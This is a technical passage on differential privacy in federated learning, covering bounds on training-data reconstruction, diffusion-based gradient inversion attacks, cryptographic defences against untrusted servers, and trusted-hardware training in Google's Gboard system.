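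Sometimes the attacker already knows that the information they want is one of a limited set of possibilities. If four digits of a number plate in a photograph are unknown, there are 10,000 possible plates, however varied the rest of the photograph may be. An attacker with a clinic's appointment list may only have to match a record to one of 30 names.

An attacker may also know other people's records. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an "informed" attacker who knows the training method, the weights of the finished model and every training record except one. This attacker may know a lot or almost nothing about the missing record.

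### Why differential privacy allows for an informed attacker

Suppose a company publishes the exact total of its 100 employees' salaries. Someone who knows none of the salaries learns only the average, but someone who knows 99 of them can work out the last one by subtraction.

The same subtraction works on simple models trained without noise. When logistic regression is at its optimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. An informed attacker can compute every gradient but one, and the missing gradient is the negative of their sum. Dividing its weight values by its bias value then gives the record, as it did for a fully connected layer.

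Neural networks seldom reach an exact optimum, so Balle and colleagues used a different method for them. The attacker trains many copies of the model, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. A second network then learns to infer the substitute from a model's weights. Given the real model's weights, this network produced recognisable copies of missing CIFAR-10 photographs. Knowing the model's starting weights helped considerably, and in federated learning every participant can know them because the server sends them out.

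Few real attackers know every record except the target's, but Balle and colleagues argue that assuming such an attacker is practical because a defence that withstands it also withstands any attacker who knows less. Federated learning can also produce attackers who come close. A server that surrounds one client with sybils (fake clients it controls) knows every other contribution to the round, as do two hospitals that collude against the third in a federation of three.

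A designer could instead treat the attacker's uncertainty about other people as a kind of noise. In the salary example, an outsider can't separate Alice's salary from the other 99. But if the company publishes a new total after she leaves, the difference between the two totals is her salary. A federated system publishes a new model every round, so this protection could easily fail.

It is safer to keep assuming an informed attacker and ask whether membership needs protecting at all. For example, everyone may know that Alice uses a social network, while the photographs she shares there are private. If only the contents of the data need protecting, less noise may be enough, because reconstruction is easier to prevent than membership inference.

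### A limit on successful reconstruction

Balle and colleagues call the corresponding guarantee *reconstruction robustness*. Let Z be the target record, drawn from a probability distribution π that describes what the attacker believes about it. Let D₋ be the other records and let ℓ measure the error of a reconstruction. A training method M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every D₋ and every attack R,

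Pr[ℓ(Z, R(M(D₋ ∪ {Z}))) ≤ η] ≤ γ

Here η is the largest error that still counts as success, and γ is the limit on the attacker's chance of success. The designer has to choose η and π. In a photograph of a car, a blurred background may not matter as long as the number plate is legible.

The limit depends on κ, the attacker's best chance of success by guessing from π alone. With ten equally likely candidates, κ is 0.1. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the following bound for T training steps that each use all the data:

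success ≤ exp(−max(0, √ln(1/κ) − √(T/2σ²))²)

With T = 100 and σ = 10, μ is 1 for the whole run and the second square root is √0.5, or about 0.71. If the attacker has a 10% chance of guessing correctly beforehand (κ = 0.1), the first square root is about 1.52. The difference is 0.81, its square is 0.66, and the limit on the attacker's chance of success after training is exp(−0.66), or about 52%. If κ is one in a million, the first square root is 3.72 and the limit is about 0.012%, which is more than a hundred times the attacker's initial chance but still very low.

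Hayes and colleagues also prove a tighter bound. If training had left out the target, the output would contain no trace of it, and an attack could succeed with probability κ at most. Including the target can raise the probability of any outcome only as far as the trade-off curve allows. When every step uses all the data, this gives

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ)

This is the formula for membership inference with κ in place of the false-positive rate. In the example, it lowers the limits from 52% to 39% and from 0.012% to 0.0087%. The improvement is larger with less noise. At μ = 2 with ten candidates, the older bound limits success to 99% and the tighter one to 76%.

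The table gives the tighter limit for secrets with different numbers of equally likely values.

| Secret | κ | Limit at μ = 1 (ε ≈ 4) | Limit at μ = 2 (ε ≈ 10) | Limit at μ = 5 (ε ≈ 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 in 2 | 84% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| One of ten photographs | 1 in 10 | 39% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| Four-digit number plate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 4.3% | 90% |
| Six-digit code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% | 0.3% | 60% |

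Noise that protects a six-digit code well may do little to protect a diagnosis. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives bounds for all three risks in its title from the trade-off curve, so a designer can treat an attacker's attempt to infer an attribute or a name in much the same way as an attempt to reconstruct a photograph.

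κ is far smaller still for an attacker who knows only the format. The chance of guessing all 3,072 values of a small photograph exactly is 1 in 256³⁰⁷², and the limit would stay below 50% until μ reached about 185. Designers should not rely on that figure, because most combinations of pixels look nothing like a photograph and an approximate copy can do as much harm as an exact one.

### How close attacks come to the limit

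Hayes and colleagues first compared attackers who see different amounts of the training. One had only the final model and used the reconstruction network described above. The other saw the noisy gradient sum at every step, subtracted the known records' gradients, and searched for an image whose gradients fit the remainders. This attacker knew nothing about the target except its size and brightness range.

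In tests on 1,000 images from each dataset, the attack on the gradients was far more accurate at large ε. It began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on handwritten digits (MNIST), and between ε = 1,000 and ε = 10,000 on CIFAR-10 photographs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these ranges correspond to a μ of roughly 11 to 41 for MNIST and 41 to 137 for CIFAR-10. The attack on the final model failed at any reasonable privacy setting. The gradient results are the relevant ones for federated learning, because clients can work out each round's noisy sum from the models they receive.

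Those thresholds apply only to an attacker without a list of candidates. In the next experiment, the attacker had ten candidate photographs, one of which was the target. The attacker scored each candidate by how far the noisy remainders pointed in the direction of its gradients, as auditors do with canaries, and chose the one with the highest total. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was close to the tighter bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. So at ε = 10 this attacker usually finds the right photograph, while one who starts from random pixels would need a far larger ε.

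The limit was less tight for long shortlists combined with large ε, but still fairly tight for 1,024 candidates when ε was below 10. The attacks therefore suggest that the theory does not overstate the risk from shortlists by much.

The sampling rate changed the risk of reconstruction even when ε stayed the same. With ε = 4, 100 steps and ten candidates, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when each used nearly all the data. The attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. The risk depends on the trade-off curve's height at κ, which ε and δ alone don't determine. To limit reconstruction, a designer should calculate that height from the actual training settings.

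### Generative models as prior knowledge

Most attackers can download a diffusion model, even if they have neither a shortlist nor all the other records. Such a model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and can create a new image from pure noise. An attacker can use it to turn a noisy reconstruction into a plausible picture.

*GUIDE*, the 2025 attack by Carletti and colleagues, trains a denoising model to correct the flaws in images reconstructed by one particular existing attack. The attacker runs that existing attack on public images, then trains the model on about 100,000 pairs of flawed reconstructions and their originals. The researchers scored the results with DreamSim, a measure of visual difference on which lower is better.

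For faces, the denoising model reduced the difference from 0.56 to 0.30, even though clients had trained for five passes under FedAvg. The difference still fell from 0.54 to 0.37 when the public faces came from a different collection than the clients' faces, so the attacker doesn't need public data that closely matches the clients' data.

A small amount of noise removed most of the advantage. For batches of eight ImageNet photographs, the denoising model improved the score from 0.60 to 0.45 without noise, from 0.73 to 0.61 with noise of 0.0001, and only from 0.87 to 0.84 with noise of 0.001. If the updates had length 1, noise of 0.001 would give μ = 1,000, which provides no meaningful privacy. The experiment shows that this attack is sensitive to noise, but doesn't test it against the amounts anyone would choose for differential privacy.

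Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, search for the client's picture during the diffusion process. At each denoising step, the attacker computes the gradient that the current picture would produce and adjusts the picture so that this gradient better matches the client's. Their diffusion model was trained only on faces, but the attack also recovered pictures of other subjects when no noise was added to the gradient.

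For single face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and a small convolutional network, the attack scored 41.1 dB without noise, 28.0 dB with noise of 0.01, 15.0 dB with 0.1 and 9.0 dB with 0.32. Against ResNet-18, it reached only 10.8 dB on faces even without noise, so a good prior can't make up for a gradient that the attack can hardly use. Larger batches also lowered the score, to 12.1 dB with eight images.

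Meng and colleagues conclude that adding noise alone is not enough, but they did not limit the length of the gradients first, so their noise levels don't correspond to any ε. An earlier version of the work, *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), also tested scaling gradients to length 1 before adding noise. The table gives the better score of that paper's two attacks at each noise level.

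| Noise | μ | ε as reported | ε by the exact formula | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 484 | about 5,400 | 30.0 dB |
| 0.032 | 32 | 153 | about 630 | 26.2 dB |
| 0.1 | 10 | 48 | about 92 | 22.4 dB |
| 0.32 | 3.2 | 15 | about 18 | 18.6 dB |

The reported ε values come from a textbook formula proven only for ε below 1. The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives higher values, especially in the top rows. The clearest reconstructions therefore come from settings with practically no privacy, and even the bottom row offers almost none.

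The score in the bottom row probably also exaggerates what an attacker would get. At each noise level, Huang and colleagues reported the intermediate picture closest to the original, which an attacker without the original couldn't identify. At the strongest noise levels, they found little resemblance beyond general features, such as a smiling man with fair hair and dark glasses. Those features may still be private, but the attacker can't be sure they came from the original rather than the diffusion model.

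### An attacker with the best possible view

*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly what a generative prior adds, because its attack does not depend on a difficult search for the image. A malicious server designs a network whose gradient is the image itself. After clipping and noise, the server receives a dimmed, noisy copy, which it cleans up with a diffusion model.

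The diffusion model worked surprisingly well at μ = 20, which corresponds to an ε of about 280. Once the attacker has undone the dimming, the noise on each colour value is about eleven times the whole brightness range, so a person can't see anything of the original photograph. But a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 colour values, and the model combined the faint evidence from all of them into a picture that shared general features with the original. At μ = 5 and below, its pictures were no more like the original than any other image from the dataset.

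A diffusion model always produces a convincing picture, even from pure noise, so the attacker needs a way to tell which features come from the target and which the model added. Schwethelm and colleagues had the model produce five pictures from the same noisy image and compared them. Features that stay the same across all five probably come from the target. In their example, hair colour remained consistent down to μ = 20, and the person's gender down to μ = 5.

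The quality of the prior mattered most when the noise was strong. A model trained on general photographs did worse on faces than one trained on faces, and worse still on chest X-rays. With weak noise, even a poorly matched model gave reasonable results.

Schwethelm and colleagues concluded that no existing bound models realistic priors well. If the attacker had a shortlist of 256 photographs that included the target, the tighter bound would allow 99% success at μ = 5, the same noise level at which the diffusion model produced unrelated pictures. Calculations for an attacker without any prior underestimate the attack, and the paper's results lay between the two.

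### Measuring the prior in bits

A bound in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) addresses part of this gap. It assumes that the attacker knows all the other records and the exact distribution from which the target comes. The paper divides the attacker's average error by that of the best guess made without the model. For images, that guess is the average image. A ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful, and a ratio of 0 means perfect reconstruction.

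The calculation has two parts. One limits how much information the training run reveals about a single record. With Gaussian noise and no random sampling, that is at most about 0.72 μ² bits on average, or 0.72 bits at μ = 1, 18 bits at μ = 5 and 289 bits at μ = 20. The other part measures how unpredictable the record was to begin with. In the simplest case, a record consists of m independent features that follow the same normal distribution. If training reveals b bits, then

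error ratio ≥ 2^(−b/m)

At μ = 10, a run reveals at most 72 bits. If the record has 72 such features, the attacker can at best halve the error. With 720, the error stays above 93% of its original value. The same leakage therefore does less harm when the data are harder to predict.

The features of real images aren't independent, so Bourne and Allison use a sample to estimate how unpredictable the images are, with a stated level of confidence. On four image datasets, the resulting limits still ruled out accurate reconstruction at some values of ε above 10. Earlier limits on average error applied only to attackers who ignore what they know about the data, so those limits didn't cover the attacks that use diffusion models.

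An attacker who reads the number plate in a photograph but gets the rest wrong has a large average error, even though the leak is serious. The method therefore lets the designer measure error in a chosen region or feature instead of across all pixels. It also averages error over people, so it doesn't guarantee the same error for everyone.

Knowing the structure of the data can make reconstruction much easier. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) examines linear regression and finds that reconstruction becomes feasible when μ²/2, where μ is the privacy parameter, approaches the number of dimensions of the data. For 3,072 independent dimensions, that happens at a μ of about 78. If the attacker knows that the data vary in only 50 dimensions, it happens at a μ of 10. The experiments use synthetic data, so the threshold may be less sharp for real photographs,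 but the reasoning explains why a better description of the data lets an attacker succeed despite more noise.

### Is a large ε safe enough?

Designers have good reason to want a larger ε because it can make a model more accurate. When Hayes and colleagues adapted the last layer of an existing image network to CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62% at ε = 1, 89% at ε = 10, 91% at ε = 100 and 94% without privacy. Balle and colleagues prove that a defence against reconstruction can allow ε to grow with the number of dimensions in a record, as long as ε grows more slowly than that number and the attacker's prior meets some mild conditions.

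These results depend on a prior that may not last. The mathematics holds for any κ, but the designer has to guess what future attackers will know. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the secret beforehand, a designer might choose μ = 2, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.3%. If a later data breach narrows the possibilities to ten, the limit rises to 76%, and the designer can't add more noise to models and updates that attackers have already copied.

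Generative models are also improving, and attacks that use them already recover more from the same noisy message than older attacks did. Choosing the noise by testing known attacks is therefore risky, as with the text attacks described earlier. The bounds are a better basis if the designer calculates them for a well-informed attacker and for the smallest detail that could cause harm.

On this evidence, an ε of 10 can be enough to hide the contents of a detailed photograph when everyone already knows that the person took part. It is a poor choice for a diagnosis or any other secret with few possible values, because the attacker can learn the secret without reconstructing anything else. Many records contain both kinds of information. For example, a medical scan has millions of pixels, but the patient may most want to hide a single yes-or-no fact.

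### Facts about whole groups

Differential privacy doesn't hide general facts, however small ε is. Suppose a hospital's training data include 2,000 workers from one factory, and 80% of them have hearing damage, compared with 20% elsewhere. A model that predicts hearing damage will learn this pattern, and it would have learned almost the same pattern without Alice's record.

An insurer that knew nothing about the factory can now guess that Alice has hearing damage and be right 80% of the time. Assuming an informed attacker, who already knows every record except Alice's, helps to separate that guess from what her own record reveals. This attacker already knows about the factory, so anything further they learn about Alice must come from her record.

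Noise strong enough to hide the pattern would also hide most of what the hospital wanted the model to learn. The gap between 20% and 80% is 1,200 workers. With μ = 0.1 for each record, the guarantee for 1,200 records together is at best μ = 120, which rules out almost no attacks.

Balle and colleagues say that property inference attacks, which look for facts about a dataset as a whole, generally don't compromise the privacy of individuals. That is reasonable if privacy means keeping one person's record secret, but a factory's workers could all face higher insurance premiums if an attack revealed something about them as a group.

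A sufficiently strong guarantee for a whole client can hide such facts about that client's data, but neither a client-level nor a record-level guarantee hides a pattern that many clients share. The people who run the training then have to decide whether the model should learn that pattern and who may use the model.

Families fall between these cases. Alice shares much of her DNA with her sister, so her sister's record can reveal something about Alice even if Alice never took part. The bound from Bourne and Allison assumes that records are independent, so it doesn't apply to relatives. A guarantee for one record doesn't cover them either. If the records of a family of four all reveal the same inherited condition, the family is protected only at 4μ.

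## Cryptographic defences against an untrusted server

Full local noise protects a client from any server, but it makes the average update so noisy that few operators would accept it. Cryptographic designs can instead stop a server from reading individual updates, singling out values that only one client supplied, watching the model during training, or leaving out the noise. These designs still depend on some other party staying honest.

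### Dividing the server

A system can divide the server's work among several organisations instead of relying on masks that clients agree on among themselves. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* describes a share-splitting system in which each of m intermediate servers adds the shares it receives from clients and sends the total to a final server, which combines the m totals into the sum of the noisy updates.

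Up to m − 1 of the m intermediate servers can pool their shares without learning anything about an individual update. If each of three servers had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%, but the risks are not independent for servers at the same cloud provider. The final server needs the total from every intermediate server, so the round stops if one of them goes offline. The design assumes that all parties follow the protocol, and it does not handle clients that drop out.

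If all m servers colluded, each client would still have its full local noise, but the privacy guarantee from that noise was weak in the experiments. Clients used ε = 0.1 per round for 1,218 rounds, which gives a total ε of about 28 at δ = 10⁻⁴ by the paper's formula.

A round took 10 seconds with secret sharing and local noise, compared with 8.4 for local noise alone and 6.5 without protection. The model had only three parameters, so these times are little guide to how long a real neural network would take. With three servers, each client also uploads three times as much data. The paper reports better accuracy than with local noise alone (R² of 0.967 against 0.936), but secret sharing can't be the cause, because the servers add up the same noisy updates apart from a tiny rounding error.

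*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) uses two servers to add the noise. Each client expands a short random seed into a mask, then sends the seed to one server and the masked update to the other. For 100,000 parameters, the client sends 0.4 MB, about the same as an unprotected update, whereas the older system Prio needs 59 MB. The servers work together to discard outliers and add up the remaining updates, without either server seeing an individual update. Each server then adds its own noise to the sum.

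One server may collude with every client except the target, so each server must add enough noise to protect the target on its own. Chandran and colleagues give each server half the privacy budget ε, which doubles the noise it adds. This is more noise than necessary, because the servers publish only one sum and the honest server's noise alone would guarantee ε/2.

A more serious problem is how the servers set the amount of noise. They compare updates bit by bit, total each client's differences from all the others, and discard clients whose totals are unusual. They then set the noise from the spread of these totals. This spread does not limit how much one client can change the sum, because two updates can have similar totals and still be far apart. The spread also depends on private data, and an attacker who supplies most of the updates can influence it. Clipping each update to a fixed norm,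 which honest clients could do themselves, would avoid these problems.

With 100 clients, the two servers exchange 7 GB per round. Comparing every pair of updates takes 6.8 GB, while adding up the updates takes 0.19 GB. Without an attack, accuracy on handwritten digits was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for plain averaging. On a task that recognises people's movements from phone sensors, it was 86.7%, compared with 93.3% for plain averaging. If the two servers collude, they recover each update exactly, because the clients add no noise of their own.

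### Thresholds for single values

Secure aggregation reveals every entry of the sum, even one that only the target supplied, and the attack by Pasquini and colleagues exploits this. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a method that keeps an entry hidden unless enough clients contributed to it.

A small, randomly chosen group of users, called decryptors, makes this decision. Each client finds the entries of its update that are not close to zero and adds extra masks to them, one for each decryptor. It sends the server the masked update and a list of those entries. The server forwards the lists to the decryptors, who count the contributors to each entry and release their masks only where the count reaches the threshold.

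Suppose the threshold is three and only Alice contributed to entry 7. A malicious server could claim that Ben and Chen did too. The decryptors would then release the masks for all three, but the sum contains only Alice's mask, so subtracting the released masks leaves a random number.

Colluding clients can contribute to any entry, so the threshold must exceed their number. If 10 of 100 clients may collude and every revealed value should include contributions from at least five honest clients, the threshold must be 15. The protocol also assumes that fewer than a third of the decryptors collude or drop out, and that clients can obtain one another's genuine keys.

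In a simulation with 256 clients, 40 decryptors and five million parameters, the extra masks covered 10% of each update. They added 7.6 seconds to a round and increased traffic by 21% for each user and 7% for the server. Accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed when all clients held similar data. When each client had only two of the ten digits, fewer clients contributed to the same entries, and accuracy fell by up to five percentage points at thresholds of 20 and 30.

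The lists are a serious weakness. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard model, a non-zero entry shows that the user typed a particular word. Secure aggregation hides which user typed it, but this protocol reveals the user to the server. The canary attack by Pasquini and colleagues would also still work, because it only requires checking whether one particular entry is zero. The paper accepts this leakage, and the protocol is designed only to prevent reconstruction.

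Thresholds are also hard to combine with differential privacy. If clients add noise to every entry, all entries become non-zero and the count is meaningless. If they make the lists before adding noise, the lists reveal exact facts about their data, and the privacy guarantee no longer covers everything the server sees.

### Training on an encrypted model

In *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) keep the model encrypted throughout training. The clients create a joint public key, but each holds only part of the secret key, so all of them must take part to decrypt anything. In each round, the server sends the encrypted model to a few clients, who train it without decrypting it. The server then averages their encrypted results.

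Noise is needed only when someone wants to see the model. The server copies the encrypted model, adds noise to the copy, and sends it to the clients to decrypt. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't affect later rounds.

The main threat model assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that the server doesn't collude with clients. All clients except the target may pool what they know. In a second threat model, the server may join them. Noise added by the server then gives no protection against it, because the server can subtract that noise. Each client therefore sends an encrypted share of the noise. Even clients not selected for the round have to send a share, because the model still contains traces of their training in earlier rounds.

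The table shows how much noise hides the target's contribution in a released model when five of 100 clients take part in the round. Here s is the standard deviation of the noise each client would add to its update if there were no encryption.

| System | Who colludes | Noise around the target's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption, noise from each client | All other clients, with or without the server | s |
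| Encryption, noise from the server | All other clients | 2.2s |
| Encryption, noise from all 100 clients | All other clients and the server | 0.22s |

Collusion by the server therefore cuts the noise protecting the target to a tenth, which is less than the target would have without encryption. To bring it back to s, every client would have to add about 4.5 times as much noise, which would raise the noise in the released model from 0.45s to 2s.

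The tests trained a model on 100 people's handwriting for 500 rounds. With the stronger noise setting, encrypted training with a single release at the end reached a test loss of 1.09 and an estimated ε of 4.32, compared with 2.37 and 7.26 when clients added noise in every round. With weaker noise and an inspection after every round, the estimated ε values were closer, at 8.43 for encrypted training and 9.13 for noise added by clients.

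These values of ε are estimated from attacks, not proven. The training procedure as described doesn't clip updates, so nothing limits how much one client can change the model, and a stronger attack could reveal more leakage. The estimates also apply only to the first threat model.

Yıldırım and colleagues simulated the encryption because the real computation would have taken too long. They cite a report that training one small image network under encryption took up to a week. Since every client must take part in decryption, the method would suit a few hospitals better than a large group of phones.

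Neither threat model covers a malicious server. Such a server could ask the clients to decrypt one person's update instead of the noisy model, and the clients couldn't tell from the encrypted data which one they had been sent. If a single client passed on the result, the server would have the exact update.

### Extra noise for missing clients

Clients that drop out, leave out their noise or reveal it to the attacker weaken distributed noise, so a cautious designer has everyone add more. If at least H clients will add noise that the attacker doesn't know, each adds

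noise per client ~ N(0, σ²C²/H)

For example, if the designer expects up to 25 of the 100 clients in a round to drop out and up to 11 of the others to withhold their shares, that leaves H = 64. With C = 1 and σ = 1, each client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 instead of about 0.1.

| What happens in the round | Noise with ordinary shares | μ | Noise with extra shares | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
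| All 100 clients add noise | 1.01 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 25 drop out | 0.87 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.9 |
| 25 drop out and 11 withhold their shares | 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Only the target adds noise | 0.10 | 10 | 0.13 | 8 |

The extra noise keeps μ at or below 1 in the first three cases, but it makes the sum 25% noisier than intended when everyone follows the protocol. It barely helps a client who is alone among sybils, because protecting that client would require H = 1, and every client would then have to add full local noise.

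*Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that, in a test with 16 parties and handwritten digits, accuracy fell as the assumed number of honest parties, H, shrank. With H = 1, the sum carried four times the necessary noise, and the model was unusable at every finite ε tested.

In that paper's alternative, the parties draw the noise together in a cryptographic computation. No party knows or controls the result, so none can withhold or subtract a share, and a single draw is enough. Accuracy matched that of central noise at every privacy budget. But running the computation together is easier for 16 institutions than for thousands of phones.

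### Proving that the noise is correct

A server that adds central noise must keep the noise secret, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. A dishonest server can therefore leave out the noise, or choose values that distort the result, and blame chance for anything suspicious. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) shows how a server can prove that it drew the noise correctly without revealing it.

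The method is for counts, such as how many people have a certain illness. The noise is the number of heads in a long series of coin flips, and its distribution has nearly the same bell shape as that of Gaussian noise. The server and a verifier, such as an auditor, produce the noise together in four steps.

1. **Commitment.** The server chooses a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each coin and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, since it hides the bit but prevents the server from changing it later. The server also proves that each envelope contains a 0 or a 1, without showing which.
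2. **Joint randomness.** The server and the verifier then flip a public coin for each secret bit. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides the flip. The coin is fair if at least one of them chose at random.
3. **Combination.** If the public coin is 1, the server reverses its secret bit. If it is 0, the bit stays the same.
4. **Proof.** The server publishes the true count plus the number of 1s. Commitments can be multiplied to give a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the verifier can check this total against the envelopes without opening them.

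With four coins, for example, the bits might be as follows.

| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's secret bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The noise is 3, so a true count of 57 becomes 60. Readers subtract 2, the average number of 1s, and get 58. The server can't bias the result because it chose its bits before seeing the public coins, and the verifier can't work out the noise because those bits stay secret.

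The clients publish commitments to their data as well, so the final check also fails if the server ignores or changes someone's contribution. The proof protects people from a server that leaves out the noise, but a single server still sees all their data.

Clients can hide their data from the servers too by splitting each value into shares and sending each share to a different server. All but one of the servers may collude and subtract the noise they added, so each server has to add enough noise to protect the result by itself. With two servers, the noise in the result has twice the variance that a trusted server would need.

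The main obstacle is the number of coins required. By the formula that Biswas and Cormode use, a single count with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs about 1,200 coins. A model with a million parameters would need more than a billion per round, and more still because one client can change every parameter.

Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, speed up the proof by using noise from a discrete Laplace distribution instead. The server commits to a secret seed, the verifier then supplies a second seed, and a fixed calculation turns their sum into noise. The server proves that it did the calculation correctly. Producing this proof was between 50 and about four million times faster than with coin flips, with the largest gains for strong privacy. The coin-flip method took more than 30 minutes for a single number at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

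The verifier's seeds also prevent servers from coordinating their noise. Without them, one server could add 5.2 and another −5.2, values that would each look correct but cancel when summed. Sun and He assume that the verifier follows the protocol but may try to learn private information, and that any number of servers may try to cheat.

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to test whether the noise looks right. In the three-server system of *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, a second server adds its own noise to hide the first server's values, and the third checks whether the sum has the expected distribution. This would catch noise that is too weak, but not predictable values with the right distribution. Sun and He also report that a backdoor hidden in a privacy library can greatly weaken the protection while producing output that no practical test can distinguish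 from properly generated noise. A proof of the calculation rules out such a change, but it can't stop a server from sharing its seed.

Clients can similarly prove that they added their noise correctly. In *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), the client commits to its data and its part of the randomness before the server sends the other part. The client then proves that it calculated its noisy answer correctly. This proof would stop attackers from leaving out their noise to strengthen a backdoor, as they did in earlier experiments, but the method works for simple statistics, not model updates.

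Proofs also don't stop a party from quitting the protocol early. Biswas and Cormode don't count a dishonest party's early exit as a breach, because the others notice and discard the result. Over thousands of training rounds, however, a server could abandon rounds with unfavourable noise, and the noise in the remaining rounds would no longer follow the intended distribution. A system would have to limit how often a server may restart a round.

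### Which designs withstand sybils

Sybils can help an attacker subtract noise that other clients supplied, but not noise that the target or an honest server added. The table assumes that the server colludes with 99 sybils in a round with one real client.

| Defence | Does it still protect the client? |
|---|---|
| Several servers, full local noise | Yes, through the client's own noise |
| Two servers that each add full noise | Yes, if the other server is honest and clients clip to a fixed norm |
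| Thresholds for single values | No, because sybils can contribute to every entry |
| Encrypted training, noise from the server | No, because the server knows the noise |
| Encrypted training, noise from all clients | Only weakly, through the client's small share |
| Extra noise for missing clients | Only weakly, unless each client adds the full local amount |
| Proven noise from one server | No, because the server sees the data |
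| Proven noise from several servers | Yes, if one of them is honest |
| Proof that clients added their noise | No, because sybils can comply and still reveal their noise |

The designs that fail can still work if sybils are a minority and the server can't choose who takes part. The protocol with thresholds selects clients using a public source of random numbers. If 10% of enrolled clients are sybils and each round draws 100 clients at random, only about four rounds in a million would include more than 25 sybils. The extra noise in the earlier example would cover 25 sybils and 11 dropouts. This protection depends on someone other than the server limiting how many sybils can enrol.

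## Running the training inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a computation secret from the operator of the machine and can prove which program is running. A server that adds central noise inside a TEE could give clients accurate models without requiring them to trust the operator. The operator would also gain little from Sybils, because it never sees the noise.

Google now trains some of its Gboard models inside trusted hardware. The system relies on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect an entire virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the software that normally controls every virtual machine on a server.

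### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives a phone evidence of what software is running inside the protected virtual machine before the phone sends any data. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software in the machine's memory, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The software creates a pair of encryption keys and gives the public one to the processor. The processor uses the chip's secret key to sign a report that links the hash to that public key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the signing key is genuine.

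The phone checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected value, and encrypts its data with the public key from the report. Only the program inside the protected machine holds the matching private key.

The processor measures only the first software to load. Eichner and colleagues therefore start with firmware small enough for one expert to read in full. That firmware measures the next layer of software, which measures the one after it, up to the application. Google also publishes the source code and build instructions, so anyone can compile the program and check that it produces the same hash.

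Attestation identifies a program, but it doesn't show whether the program is safe, where the machine is, or who can open its case.

### From the phone to the finished model

Google first used the design in production for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model inside the protected machines summarises people's uploads before the system releases noisy totals. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to model training. The system's central component is a key service, which itself runs in TEEs and holds the keys to all uploaded data.

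1. Engineers write an access policy, which contains the training program and the hashes of the software that may run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
2. The phone downloads the policy and the key service's public key. It checks the attestation, and checks that both the policy and the key service's software appear in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Its part is then finished.
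4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in other TEEs. The key service verifies their software and releases the decryption keys only if it matches the policy.
5. The main machine shares out the work among others that it has verified in the same way. Only results that the program explicitly releases, such as a noisy model, leave the TEEs unencrypted.

The phone therefore uploads its raw data in encrypted form instead of computing an update. The original definition of federated learning ruled this out. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition based on whether clients control their data, which programs may use it and how the results are anonymised.

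Running the training inside trusted hardware makes a failure of the protection more serious. An attacker who gets past the encryption can read the training examples directly, whereas one who broke into the old system might get an update and would have to reconstruct text from it.

The key service must also stop the operator from repeating a round with fresh noise and averaging the results to remove some of the noise. Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but resuming from an earlier one would release round 200 a second time. The key service stores the record of which states are allowed alongside the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record would also lose access to the data.

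Deletion is harder to guarantee because TEEs have no reliable clock of their own. The key service erases its keys after a set period, such as 30 days. Phones refuse keys with clearly wrong dates, but an operator could still slow the clock after the data have arrived and keep the data readable for longer.

### Results on Gboard

In the old system, a phone had to be available while a round was running to contribute. Daly and colleagues compared the systems on a Japanese language model, with 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each. Over 38 days, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never completed it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

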